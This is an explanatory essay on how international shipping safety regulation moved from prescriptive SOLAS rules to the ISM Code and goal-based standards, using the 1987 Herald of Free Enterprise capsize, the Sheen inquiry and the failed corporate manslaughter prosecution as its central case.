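# From prescriptive rules to safety management systems and goal-based standards in international shipping

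## How ships were regulated before 1987

The safety rules for international shipping come mainly from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency where governments negotiate treaties on ships. For most of the twentieth century, those rules covered the ship itself, including its hull, lifeboats, radio and fire protection. Since 1987, IMO has added two other kinds of rule. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which its members adopted in 1993, requires shipping companies to build and audit their own safety systems. Goal-based standards set objectives that other bodies' detailed construction rules must meet. Both leave more of the work of regulation to organizations other than the regulator, and people in shipping still disagree about how much they improved safety. The dispute is also relevant outside the industry because developers of the most capable AI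 models now write safety frameworks that somewhat resemble a shipping company's safety system.

### Rules written after disasters

The main treaty on ship safety is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, known as SOLAS. The sinking of the liner Titanic in April 1912, which killed more than 1,500 people, led Britain to propose an international conference. The delegates adopted the first SOLAS in January 1914. Death at sea was common then. *The ISM Code*, a law thesis (Mendoza Garcia, 2001), estimates that between 700 and 800 people died each year from British ships alone.

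The Titanic had carried too few lifeboats, and Article 40 of the new convention prohibited a ship from having more people on board at any point in a voyage than it had places for in its lifeboats and pontoon lifeboats. Other provisions required a lifejacket for every person, emergency lighting and certified lifeboatmen, while technical regulations set the specifications of the boats, the lifejackets and the davits (the small cranes that lower a boat to the water). Article 40 is a prescriptive rule, one that states the exact equipment, dimension or action required. An inspector can check compliance by counting. A ship with lifeboat places for 900 people breaches the rule if it carries 901, regardless of the crew's skill or the conditions on the route.

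The First World War kept the 1914 convention from coming into force, but new versions followed in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974, each longer than the last. The 1948 version required cargo ships of 500 gross tons and above to hold a safety equipment certificate. According to IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements*, governments in 1960 extended to cargo ships many measures that had applied only to passenger ships. Pollution came onto the agenda in 1967, when the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled 120,000 tons of crude oil, and a separate treaty on pollution from ships, MARPOL, followed in 1973.

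IMO dates from a convention of 1948 and began work in 1958, under an older name that it kept until 1982. Its committees draft a treaty, a conference of states adopts it, and each state then decides whether to accept it. Acceptance was slow. The 1974 SOLAS needed acceptance by 25 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, and it did not come into force until May 1980. When a series of tanker accidents occurred before then, governments had to negotiate a separate protocol in 1978 because they could not amend a convention that was not yet in force.

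Amendments to earlier versions of the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) convention needed express approval from member states, usually two thirds of them. The 1974 convention replaced this with "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless an agreed number of states object before then. IMO's *International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1974* describes the procedure. Governments then used it to add technical rules quickly.

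### Who enforces the rules

IMO cannot enforce the treaties its members agree on. Enforcement is the job of the flag state, the country where a ship is registered. Each flag state turns the treaties into its own law and certifies its own ships. Mendoza Garcia notes that states differ widely in expertise, money and the priority they give enforcement.

Many flag states delegate surveys to classification societies, private bodies that write technical rules for ships and survey ships against them. A society that acts for a flag state is called a recognized organization (RO). This arrangement gives small maritime administrations access to engineers they could not employ themselves. It also leaves some doubt about how far a certificate can be relied on, because a society mainly checks that a ship meets the society's own rules. Mendoza Garcia asks whether such a check should also count as proof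 that the ship is fit for sea.

Until about the mid-1960s, most of the world's shipping belonged to a small group of countries, including Japan, the United States, Britain, France and Norway. According to Bhattacharya's *The effectiveness of the ISM Code* (2012), these countries set high standards for admission to their registers, and their owners mostly employed domestic crews with union support. From the late 1960s, growing numbers of owners moved their ships to open registries, which accept ships from foreign owners. Leading examples were Panama, Liberia and Cyprus. Owners moved to cut costs, because these registries had more lenient standards and, above all, looser rules on whom they could employ and on what terms. The old system had relied on flag states that were willing and able to discipline their own shipowners, but owners could now avoid that discipline by changing flags.

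Coastal countries bore the risk of accidents involving foreign ships. In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. In *History • Mission*, Deutsche Flagge, the German flag administration's information service, attributes the accident to steering gear failure, poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate crew training and deficient safety management on board. That same month, several European maritime authorities had signed a modest agreement in The Hague on inspecting foreign ships. According to the Paris MoU, the body that now runs the inspection scheme, public anger after the spill pushed governments towards a much broader agreement.

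Fourteen maritime authorities signed the *Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, Paris, 1982*. Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they visit. Each authority undertook to reach, within three years, a number of inspections equal to 25% of the individual foreign ships that called at its ports in a year. Inspectors first checked a ship's certificates and documents. They looked further only if papers were missing or invalid, or if there were "clear grounds", such as a crew member's complaint, to think the ship fell well short of the rules. If a defect was clearly hazardous, the authority had to ensure it was fixed before the ship sailed, and could detain the ship. It could also let the ship go to another port for repairs if the trip was safe enough. The scheme has since grown to 27 authorities, with Russia currently suspended.

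Port state control gave coastal countries a check on lax flag states, but it originally relied heavily on the flag state's own paperwork. For example, if a ship carried a safe manning document from its flag state and its crew matched that document, the port inspector was to accept that the crew was sufficient, unless the flag state had plainly ignored IMO's guidelines when it issued the document.

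### Four ways to regulate a door

A rule on lifeboat places is only one way to regulate. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort regulation by whether the regulator steps in when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its actions produce outputs, some of which harm other people.

Prescriptive regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer call "technology-based", applies at the acting stage. The regulator specifies the equipment a firm must use or the steps it must follow. Performance-based regulation applies at the output stage. The regulator specifies a result that the firm must achieve or avoid, and the firm chooses the means. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces this idea to the Code of Hammurabi. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. The firm must analyse its own risks, write its own procedures and check that it follows them, while the regulator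 specifies only the elements that a plan must contain.

Coglianese and Lazer do not treat the goal-based standard, which is important in shipping, as a separate category. Such a standard states objectives and functions and leaves the detailed means to other rules or to the designer. It closely resembles a performance standard, but in practice its objective may be too broad to measure directly, and the party that has to meet it may be a classification society writing rules rather than a company running ships.

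The differences are easier to see with a single hazard. Cars board a vehicle ferry through a large door in its hull, which somebody must shut before the ship sails. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. The wording below is illustrative.

| Type of rule | Stage | Requirement for the door | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Acting | A crew member closes and locks the door before the ship leaves the berth; a light on the bridge shows whether it is shut | The lock, the light and, if present at departure, the door |
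| Performance-based | Output | No more than a stated amount of water enters through the doorway in a stated sea | A test result, or the flooding after it has happened |
| Goal-based | Output, as a broad objective | The hull stays watertight at sea, and the master can confirm before departure that every opening is shut | The reasoning by which a designer or a classification society shows that its solution meets the objective |
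| Management-based | Planning | The company identifies an open door as a hazard, decides who shuts it, who checks and who tells the master, then trains the crew, keeps records and corrects failures | The written procedure, the records and the crew's knowledge of both |

An inspector who boards the ferry in port will usually find the door properly open, because cars are driving through it. Under any of the four types, an inspector who visits only occasionally cannot observe whether the crew shuts the door at every departure for the rest of the year.

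### The case for and against each type

Prescriptive rules work best where firms resemble one another and their technology changes slowly, because the regulator can find one good solution and impose it on everyone. Owners have little room to argue, and inspectors need only modest expertise. But one solution fits some firms badly. It may require expensive equipment where the risk is small and too little equipment where the risk is large. A firm that must install a particular device also has no reason to look for a better one.

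Performance standards avoid this by leaving the choice of means to the firm, which normally knows its own operations better than any official does. But the regulator has to be able to measure the result. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of chemical accidents, which are already improbable and for which there is no simple test of safe handling. The same is true of a capsize. A company might sail many times with a door open without harm, so its record would not reveal the danger. A regulator can solve part of the problem with a proxy, such as a test of the door's seals, but that test does not measure the habits of the people who shut the door.

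Goal-based standards are appealing where designs change quickly, because a designer with a new kind of ship does not have to wait for someone to rewrite the rules. They also record the purpose of a detailed rule. However, they shift the burden to whoever must judge whether a proposed solution is good enough, and that person needs to know almost as much as the designer. A broadly worded objective also lets an unwilling firm argue for the cheapest solution that will pass.

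Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation is most justified where other instruments fail because firms are too varied for one technical solution and results are too hard to measure. It leaves decisions to the people who know most about the risks. Managers and employees may also follow rules they wrote themselves more readily than rules from outside. However, "good management" is hard to define. Vague criteria leave an inspector unable to tell a poor system from an adequate one, while very detailed criteria take away the flexibility that this kind of regulation is meant to give firms.

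A similar system in American food safety had discouraging results in its first years. The Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year, and on about half of those visits the product line under inspection was not running, so the inspector reviewed paperwork. After three years, most processors still had plans that broke the agency's rule. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant continuously, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, because they lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself.

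Coglianese and Lazer model the choice of a firm that does not want to comply in two steps. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost C, and then whether to carry out the plan, for a payoff M that it learns only after planning and that may be negative. The regulator can set expected penalties P₁ for failing to plan and P₂ for planning and then doing nothing. The firm carries out its plan if M > −P₂. It plans if E(M) − C > −P₁, where E(M) is the payoff it expects beforehand.

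Some firms will carry out plans once they are required to write them. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of the facilities reported completing at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably a harder one, in which firms gain from neither planning nor carrying out the plan, so the regulator must enforce both.

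Policing only the second step can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal an improvement worth $1 million. It expects to gain $100,000, so it will spend up to that amount on planning. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard the regulator would force it to fix for $2 million. The firm now expects to lose $100,000 by planning, so it does better not to plan unless it is penalized for failing to do so. A firm that does plan has a reason to leave expensive hazards out of its written plan, and these may be the ones an inspector would never find alone.

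Private auditors can stretch a regulator's resources, but if firms choose and pay them, they probably have some incentive to be lenient, so the regulator must watch the auditors as well as the firms. Shipping had faced this problem for as long as classification societies had surveyed ships on behalf of flag states. Bhattacharya argues that policymakers turned to self-regulation because open registries had severely weakened flag-state control. On Coglianese and Lazer's model, however, management-based regulation works on reluctant firms only if the government can make P₁ or P₂ large enough to matter, and a flag state that inspects hulls badly seems unlikely to assess management well.

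### The Robens report

The best-known argument for self-regulation of safety concerned British workplaces on land. In 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review health and safety at work, and the committee reported in 1972. Payne (2018), a lawyer in Queensland, reproduced the full report in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing* as a precedent for reform in another field.

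About 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain. The committee first complained that there was "too much law": nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules, some for processes that industry had abandoned. It thought this detail taught people to see safety as the responsibility of outside inspectors. The rules also did not address most accidents. When factory inspectors monitored 140 construction sites for six months in 1966, only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents came from clear breaches of regulations. More inspection would not solve the problem either, because there were only about 450 general factory inspectors for around 400,000 premises. The committee wanted fewer laws, with the main responsibility on those who create risks and those who work with them, and inspectors who would advise on safety organisation as well as machinery.

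The report led to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. According to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*, admirers and critics agree that it changed British regulation fundamentally, though the critics call its philosophy naive.

The committee's terms of reference excluded transport workers while they were directly engaged in transport operations, which ruled out ships under way. The committee accepted that transport legislation should continue to cover this work, but it noted an oddity in port. The Docks Regulations covered a ship's crew when they loaded cargo but not when they painted the ship, even if shore workers painting alongside them were covered.

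## The Herald of Free Enterprise and what the inquiry found

The Robens committee left ships under way to transport law, which dealt mostly with the ship and its crew. The loss of the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in March 1987 drew attention to the company ashore. The government appointed Mr Justice Sheen, an Admiralty judge, to investigate with four assessors. According to Hansard (1987), he delivered his report on 24 July, and the Transport Secretary, Paul Channon, made a statement to the House of Commons the same day. The report, *mv Herald of Free Enterprise: Report of Court No. 8074*, remains the main source on the accident and the company's part in it.

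### From the berth to the capsize

The Herald of Free Enterprise was a roll-on/roll-off (ro-ro) vehicle ferry owned by Townsend Car Ferries, which later became P & O European Ferries (Dover). The company had ordered the ship for the route between Dover and Calais, where ramps served both vehicle decks at once. The berth at Zeebrugge, in Belgium, had a single ramp, which could not reach the upper vehicle deck at the highest tides. Crews therefore pumped water into ballast tanks near the bow to lower the deck to the ramp. The pumps were too slow to empty the tanks before departure, so the ship left with its bow lower than its stern.

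The crossing to Zeebrugge took about four and a half hours, compared with 90 minutes to Calais. Because officers had more time at sea on the longer route, the company assigned one fewer deck officer to it, which left fewer officers available during loading.

On 6 March the assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, was responsible for shutting the bow doors. He had opened them on arrival and then worked on cleaning and maintenance until the bosun released him. He fell asleep in his cabin and slept through the loudspeaker call to stations for departure. The bosun, who was on the car deck until that call, did not close the doors because he had never considered it part of his duties.

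The chief officer, Leslie Sabel, was in charge of loading the main car deck. A July 1984 instruction required the loading officer to make sure that the bow doors were secure when the ship left port. In practice, officers only checked that somebody was at the controls or on the way there. Sabel thought he saw Stanley coming towards the doors between the parked cars, and he left for the bridge. Under company guidance, the officer of the watch was expected on the bridge about 15 minutes before sailing, so an officer who was also loading vehicles had to be in two places at once.

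The master, David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge and had no instrument that showed their position. Nobody reported that they were open, so he assumed they were shut.

The ferry left its berth at 18:05 GMT, five minutes late, with about 459 passengers, 80 crew, 81 cars and 47 freight vehicles. The weather was good. At 18:24 it passed the outer harbour wall and accelerated. As a ship gains speed it pushes up a wave at the bow, and in shallow water the hull also sits deeper. With the bow already low, the wave rose over the sill of the open doorway and poured onto the main car deck. Experiments with a model and a sister ship supported this explanation.

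Within moments, the ship lurched to port, perhaps as far as 30 degrees. It steadied briefly as water continued to come in, then rolled more slowly onto its side about four minutes after passing the harbour wall. The port side came to rest on a shallow seabed, which alone kept the ferry from sinking completely, but water quickly filled the submerged half.

Sheen reported that at least 150 passengers and 38 crew died, a total of 188 confirmed deaths when he wrote. The figure is now 193. The company had no list of passengers' names, which made an exact count more difficult. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), from the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), gives both numbers. Britain set up the MAIB in 1989, partly because of this accident.

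### Why shallow water can capsize a ship

A ship that tilts slightly normally rights itself, because the low side sinks deeper and the water pushes it back up. Naval architects measure this tendency by the metacentric height, GM. If a ship displaces a volume of water V and tilts by a small angle θ, the turning force that rights it is proportional to V × GM × θ. A passenger ferry typically has a metacentric height of a metre or two.

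Loose water on a deck works in the opposite direction, and this is called the free surface effect. Take a flat deck of length L and breadth B that is covered by a layer of water. When the ship tilts, the surface of the water stays level. At a distance y from the centreline, the water becomes deeper by yθ on the low side and shallower by the same amount on the high side. The extra water also has leverage y. Adding up L × yθ × y across the whole breadth gives a capsizing force proportional to (L × B³/12) × θ. Subtracting this from the righting force and dividing by V shows how much metacentric height the ship loses:

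loss of GM = (L × B³/12) ÷ V

The figures in this example are illustrative, not the Herald's own. For a flooded deck 100 m long and 20 m wide, L × B³/12 is about 66,700 m⁴. Dividing this by a displacement of 8,600 cubic metres gives a loss of about 7.8 m of metacentric height. A ferry that began with 1.5 m would then have about minus 6.3 m, so any small tilt would grow.

The depth of the water does not appear in the formula, so a thin layer is initially as destabilising as a thick one. However, the formula holds only for small angles and while water covers the whole deck. If the layer is 10 cm deep, the high side of the deck is dry after a tilt of about half a degree. The water then gathers in a wedge along the low side, and its capsizing force grows more slowly. With the same illustrative figures, 200 tonnes of water would leave the ship leaning at roughly 7 degrees. A ship can survive that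 if no more water comes in, but the Herald kept taking on water because it was moving forward with its doors open. This is consistent with Sheen's description of a sudden lurch, a pause and then a slower roll.

Lengthwise walls make a large difference because the formula contains the cube of the breadth. One wall down the middle of the illustrative deck would cut the loss to a quarter, or about 1.9 m. But drivers need a clear deck to board at one end and leave at the other, and fast loading was the main commercial advantage of the design.

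### What managers ashore knew

Sheen found Stanley, Sabel and Lewry at fault and suspended the two officers' certificates. He also criticised Captain Kirby, the senior of the ship's several masters, for failing to issue and enforce clear orders. But he concluded that the more basic faults lay higher up in the company.

Sheen found that the company's ships had gone to sea with bow or stern doors open on at least five earlier occasions. In October 1983 the assistant bosun of a sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, fell asleep, and the ship left Dover with both its bow and stern doors open. Managers knew of some of these incidents but did not tell the other masters. Lewry testified that if he had known of even one, he would have required a report that the doors were shut before he left the berth.

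Masters had also proposed a remedy. In June 1985 a captain of the Pride wrote to the chief marine superintendent, the manager who dealt with the ships' officers, that nothing on the bridge showed whether the bow and stern doors were closed. He suggested adding indicator lights to an existing panel. One manager who saw the memo wrote on it to ask whether the officers needed an indicator to tell them that the man on the doors was "awake and sober". Another wrote, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" A different captain repeated the request in October 1986 after another incident, and a manager replied that the seaman at the controls could see the doors close for himself. Within days of the disaster, the company fitted lights to the remaining ships of the class.

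Managers were no more receptive to concerns about trim, the difference in depth between bow and stern. Masters had asked for a larger ballast pump to correct the trim sooner, but the company considered the price, about £25,000, too high. Masters had also complained that they could not read the ship's draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline, and that ships sometimes carried more passengers than their certificates allowed. In 1986 the company's manager at Zeebrugge circulated a memo urging staff to get full ships away 15 minutes early and to press any officer who was slow.

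The company had written procedures. One standing order required heads of department to report anything that would prevent the ship from being ready for sea. If the master heard nothing by sailing time, he was to assume that the ship was ready in all respects, including that the doors were shut. But he would also hear nothing if the person responsible for reporting was asleep, or if each officer thought the task belonged to someone else. A rule that the ship could not sail until someone reported the doors closed would have kept it in port in either case. Sheen thought the order very unsatisfactory.

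No single director at Townsend was responsible for safety, so nobody at the top of the company had the job of noticing such a flaw. In July 1986 the Department of Transport had advised every shipping company to put a named person ashore in charge of monitoring safety, and to give masters clear instructions. At a meeting with senior masters in March 1986, the chief marine superintendent had said he would rather let the roles of some senior officers evolve than define them. Sheen agreed with counsel who called this an abject abdication of responsibility. He found that the directors had not asked themselves what orders their ships needed to be safe, and that everyone in management, from the board to the junior superintendents, shared the blame. He wrote that the whole company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness".

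Some of Sheen's criticism may reflect hindsight, since investigators who know the outcome tend to find warnings everywhere. The memos are harder to dismiss because the masters wrote them up to four years before the disaster. However, Sheen studied only one company, and his findings do not show how common such management was in other fleets.

### What a technical rule could have caught

A rule requiring a door indicator on the bridge would probably have prevented this accident, because Lewry would have seen that the doors were open and stopped the ship. Design rules could also have helped. Lengthwise barriers or better drainage on the car deck would have given the crew more time, and faster pumps would have raised the bow before the ship reached open water.

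Anyone who prefers prescriptive rules can therefore argue that the Herald does not show a need to regulate management, and for this hazard the argument is strong. But nobody had written a rule requiring door lights before March 1987, although the masters had identified the hazard in 1985. The company had the information a regulator would have needed, and its managers did nothing with it. Requiring door lights after a capsize addresses only that hazard. The next accident may start with a different one, and managers may already have been warned about it.

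An equipment rule probably could not have made the managers take the masters' memos seriously or circulate reports of earlier incidents. A detailed rule could have set the number of officers on board, but not how the company divided the work among them. Pressure to sail early also came from inside the business.

The draught records show that even a precise rule can fail. British law already required a master to know the ship's draught and enter it in the official log before going to sea. On the Herald nobody normally read the draught, and officers entered fictitious figures. An inspector who checked the log would have found every entry in place. Management-based regulation is just as vulnerable, because a safety system also produces records that people can fill in without doing the work. Townsend had standing orders, a navigation guide and an instruction about the doors, so it would have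 satisfied an auditor who asked only whether the company had written procedures.

### The failed prosecution of the company

Sheen's court could suspend an officer's certificate, but it could punish the company only by ordering it to pay costs. Families of the dead wanted more. At the inquest, the jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases, and in June 1989 the Director of Public Prosecutions charged the company and seven individuals, ranging from the assistant bosun to directors, with manslaughter. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes the prosecution in *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996).

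The company first argued that only a human being could commit manslaughter. The judge, Mr Justice Turner, rejected this and accepted that a corporation could be convicted of it, according to Douglas's *Master or Servant*. But on 19 October 1990, after 27 days, Turner told the jury that there was not enough evidence against the company or five of the individual defendants, including Lewry. The prosecution then dropped its case against Sabel and Stanley, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*.

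The obstacle was the identification doctrine, under which the law treated the state of mind of a company's most senior people as the company's own. The jury could convict P & O only if it found at least one of those people personally guilty of manslaughter. Stanley and Sabel were too junior to count, and Turner held that the evidence did not show that any of the senior defendants had recklessly ignored an obvious and serious risk.

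Nor could the prosecution add together the smaller failings of several managers. Suppose one manager had heard about earlier sailings with open doors, a second had rejected a request for door indicator lights, and a third had approved the standing order. Between them they knew enough to see the danger, and a member of the public might well say that the company knew. Under the doctrine, the company was still not guilty if each manager had been only somewhat careless.

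The faults that Sheen condemned may have helped the company in court. Because no director had a clear duty for safety, it was hard to say whose failure was the company's. The Law Commission noted that a company could avoid liability more easily the more it spread responsibility among semi-independent managers. Critics it cited thought this gave unscrupulous managers a reason to decentralise safety work. By 1996 English prosecutors had brought only four manslaughter cases against companies and had won one, against a one-man business.

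The Independent reported that Turner himself criticised the weakness of the law on corporate responsibility. Nine years later, another judge still applied the same doctrine to a railway company, according to a summary of *R v Great Western Trains Co* (1999) by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 replaced the doctrine for corporate manslaughter. Under the act, a jury considers how senior managers organised the company's activities and does not need to find any one of them guilty.

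### New rules for ferries

While the criminal case was still being prepared, Britain took the technical problems to IMO and asked for emergency measures. Governments adopted a first package of SOLAS amendments in April 1988, and it came into force after 18 months, the shortest period that SOLAS allowed. They adopted a second package that October, at a special session that Britain requested and paid for, according to IMO's *Safety of ro-ro ferries*.

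IMO's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (1990) and *Resolution MSC.12(56)* (1988) contain the full texts. Several provisions correspond closely to failures on the Herald.

| Requirement | In force | Ships already built |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators on the bridge that show if a door is not fully closed or not secured | 22 October 1989 | Same date, but could keep a different approved system |
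| Cameras or leak detectors that warn the bridge of water coming through the doors | 22 October 1989 | By 22 October 1992 |
| Patrols or cameras on vehicle decks during the voyage | 22 October 1989 | Same date |
| Extra emergency lighting that works for three hours at any angle of tilt | 22 October 1989 | By 22 October 1990 |
| Loading doors closed and locked before any voyage, with the time in the log | 29 April 1990 | Same date |
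| Readable draught marks or a draught indicator, and a stability check by the master before departure | 29 April 1990 | Same date |
| A higher standard of stability after flooding | 29 April 1990 | Not at first |

The wording on indicators is prescriptive. The system must be fail-safe, so that a fault does not make an open door appear shut, and its power supply must be separate from the one that moves the doors. The rule on closing doors also includes a requirement closer to management, that the master ensure "an effective system of supervision and reporting" for the doors, but it does not specify who should report to whom. Governments evidently saw that a light on its own was not enough, but the same rule placed no corresponding duty on the company ashore.

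The stability standard, known as SOLAS 90, was the most technical change. Designers must show by calculation that a passenger ship will stay upright after damage lets water into the hull. Before the crew acts to balance the flooding, the ship may lean by no more than 15 degrees. Once it has settled, it must still withstand the greatest of three further loads: the wind, the launch of full lifeboats on one side, or passengers crowding to one side at four people per square metre. Work on the standard had begun before the Herald disaster, after another ferry, the European Gateway, capsized following a collision in 1982. The standard addresses the effects of hull damage but does not ensure that the crew closes the ship's doors.

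SOLAS 90 initially applied only to new ships, although ferries remain in service for decades. Britain went further, and by March 1990 had required every British ferry, old or new, to meet the national stability standard for new ones and had increased unannounced inspections, according to Hansard (1990). It had also issued eight sets of regulations and passed the Merchant Shipping Act 1988, which made shipowners themselves responsible for taking reasonable steps to operate their ships safely.

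Internationally, governments agreed in 1992 to phase in a slightly modified version of SOLAS 90 for existing ro-ro ferries between 1994 and 2005. In September 1994, just before the phase-in began, the ferry Estonia capsized in a Baltic storm and more than 850 people died. A conference the following year extended the full standard to existing ferries on a fixed timetable and required those carrying 400 or more passengers to be able to survive the flooding of two main compartments.

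Detailed rules for ferries continued to multiply while IMO developed its approach to safety management. In October 1989, its Assembly adopted the guidelines that led to the ISM Code, and door indicators became compulsory the same month.

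## How the ISM Code was written and what it requires

Some of the advice that went into the ISM Code is older than the Herald disaster. According to Bhattacharya, an investigation into tanker accidents in the early 1980s found poor safety management and recommended that managers ashore give captains more support. Two industry associations, the International Chamber of Shipping and the International Shipping Federation, wrote a voluntary *Code of Good Management Practice in Safe Ship Operation* and presented it to IMO in 1982. In 1986 Britain's Department of Transport issued *Good Ship Management*, the non-binding notice that advised companies to put a named person ashore in charge of monitoring safety.

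### The first guidelines

In IMO's *Resolution A.596(15)* (November 1987), its members attributed "the great majority of maritime accidents" to human error and fallibility. They told the Maritime Safety Committee, the IMO body that drafts safety rules, to write IMO's own guidelines on management aboard and ashore "as a matter of urgency", but only for passenger ro-ro ferries.

Britain wanted binding rules, so it proposed a new SOLAS chapter requiring every ferry company to designate a person ashore to monitor safety, and every ferry to carry an operating manual written by its owner under headings set by IMO. Sharma (2025), in *Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation*, traced the proposal through IMO's archives. The United States and the Soviet Union liked the idea and suggested extending it to all ships. The Netherlands thought the industry should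 write the guidelines for manuals and IMO should then scrutinise them.

The committee meanwhile began work on the guidelines and agreed that they should cover all ships. INTERTANKO, an association of tanker owners, doubted that shipping needed new rules at all. The two associations behind the 1982 code complained that the first draft was too detailed. The Nordic countries offered a shorter version, and a working group under a Swedish chairman used it as the basis for discussion in October 1988. Sweden supported Britain's proposal for a designated person, but the group rejected it on the grounds that shipping companies differed too widely for one arrangement to suit them all. The committee also decided that the SOLAS chapter was premature. Britain proposed the designated person again in April 1989, with support from Canada and an international trade union body, but lost again.

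By then it had put both ideas into national law. *The Merchant Shipping (Operations Book) Regulations 1988* (UK Government, 1988) required every British passenger ship on short sea routes to carry an operations book with instructions on 30 subjects, including recording draughts, checking passenger numbers and securing all openings in the hull. The owner also had to designate a person with experience of running ships and direct access to the board. An owner who gave that person too little authority or too few resources committed a criminal offence.

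The international guidelines in IMO's *Resolution A.647(16)* (October 1989) were much weaker and were "in a recommendatory form only". They covered many subjects that later appeared in the ISM Code, such as a written safety policy, accident investigation and emergency drills, but did not require audits or give anyone ashore specific responsibility for safety.

### How the guidelines became compulsory

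In April 1990 a fire on the Scandinavian Star, a ferry sailing between Norway and Denmark, killed more than 150 people. The official inquiry recommended that governments make the 1989 guidelines compulsory and that flag states verify compliance. British officials quoted in its report felt that other countries had treated the lessons of the Herald as applying only to Britain.

The Nordic countries took up the inquiry's recommendation in 1991 and proposed a compulsory SOLAS chapter. Sharma notes that this was the first proposal to include outside verification of a company's safety system. The Nordic countries also wanted to strengthen the guidelines with material from ISO 9000, a series of international quality management standards that many shipping companies were already adopting. Their draft included internal audits and regular reviews by management. Japan, whose voluntary code for passenger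 ship operators included a "safe operation manager" ashore, now backed Britain on the designated person.

Governments accepted the designated person that November, in IMO's *Resolution A.680(17)* (1991). The resolution also lists suggested subjects for each ship's written instructions. This list repeats the British list of 1988 almost word for word and adds several items on pollution.

Governments found it harder to agree on whether the code should be compulsory. Japan and Greece argued in 1992 that SOLAS dealt with ships and was the wrong place for rules on private companies. Greece also doubted that a flag state could certify a company that did business in another country. In December the committee settled on a voluntary code that would become compulsory in steps.

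IMO's Assembly adopted the ISM Code on 4 November 1993 in *Resolution A.741(18)*. In May 1994 a SOLAS conference made the Code binding by adding chapter IX to the convention. Denmark had sent the draft chapter straight to the conference, so the Maritime Safety Committee did not discuss the final text beforehand. Only 11 of the 23 countries in the group that prepared the draft had sent comments, mainly on which ships it should cover and from what date.

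Transport Canada's *Domestic Vessel Regulatory Oversight Programs* sets out the two stages in which ships came under the Code. Passenger ships on international voyages had to comply by 1 July 1998, as did oil tankers, chemical tankers, gas carriers, bulk carriers and high-speed cargo craft of 500 gross tonnage and above. Other cargo ships of that size and mobile offshore drilling units followed on 1 July 2002. Container ships were in the later group, according to a note on the *ISM Clause 1998* (1998) from BIMCO, a shipowners' association.

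### Disaster or weak flag states?

IMO's *Safety management and safety culture* traces the Code to several serious accidents in the late 1980s, including the loss of the Herald. Investigators found management faults in these accidents.

Bhattacharya argues that shipping turned to self-regulation because flag states had weakened under open registries. In this account, the Herald disaster only sped up work on a text that was already under discussion.

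The industry code of 1982 and the British notice of 1986 support Bhattacharya's account, because both came before the Herald capsized. His account also helps to explain why governments imposed duties on companies instead of adding more equipment rules. But IMO's Assembly asked for guidelines only after the Herald capsized, and did not adopt the Code until six years later. In Sharma's summary of the IMO papers, delegates argued about human error, differences between companies and legal form but hardly mentioned open registries, though diplomats may have preferred not to criticise each other's flags in writing.

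Sharma thinks the Scandinavian Star influenced the final rules more than the Herald did, because governments accepted the designated person and compulsory verification only after the Scandinavian Star fire. Sharma seems right about the timing, and this account is also compatible with Bhattacharya's explanation, since the ship flew the flag of the Bahamas, an open registry. However, if governments wanted a substitute for weak flag states, the Code was an incomplete one, because it left certification to those same states.

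### What a company has to do

Sections 1 to 12 of the Code set out companies' duties, and the remaining sections cover the certificates that flag states issue after outside audits. The first twelve sections took up less than six typed pages in the 1993 resolution. The current text, in IMO's *ISM Code* (2018), still uses "should" almost throughout, but SOLAS makes the Code compulsory.

Section 1 defines the "Company" as the owner or any other organization, such as a ship manager, that has taken over responsibility for operating the ship. Under the section's objectives, the company should provide for safe working practices, "assess all identified risks" to its ships, personnel and the environment, establish "appropriate safeguards" and keep improving its staff's skills. Its safety management system (SMS) should also ensure that it complies with mandatory rules and takes recommended codes and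 industry standards into account. The Code therefore added to the prescriptive rules without replacing them. For example, a ferry still needs lights that show whether its doors are shut, and the company's system should ensure that the lights work.

Section 2 requires a written policy that describes how the company will achieve these objectives. Section 3 requires the company to document the "responsibility, authority and interrelation" of everyone whose work affects safety. Townsend's chief marine superintendent, who preferred to let officers' roles evolve, would have breached this requirement. If another firm operates the ship, the owner must report that firm's name to the flag state.

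Section 4 covers the designated person ashore (DPA), who must have "direct access to the highest level of management". The DPA monitors the safety of each ship and ensures that it gets adequate resources and support from shore. If a superintendent did not approve a captain's request for door lights, the captain could take it to the DPA, who could take it to the board, though the board would not have to agree. The Code does not require the DPA to be a director, to hold a particular qualification or to work on safety full time. A company can therefore comply without making any director personally responsible for safety, which was one of the faults that Sheen found at Townsend.

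Section 5 requires the company to state clearly in its SMS that the master has "overriding authority" to make decisions about safety and may ask the company for help. Written procedures cannot cover every situation, and a master may have to depart from them to save the ship. The section does not protect a master from dismissal for using this authority. An older IMO resolution, mentioned in the Code's preamble, invited governments to provide such protection in national law.

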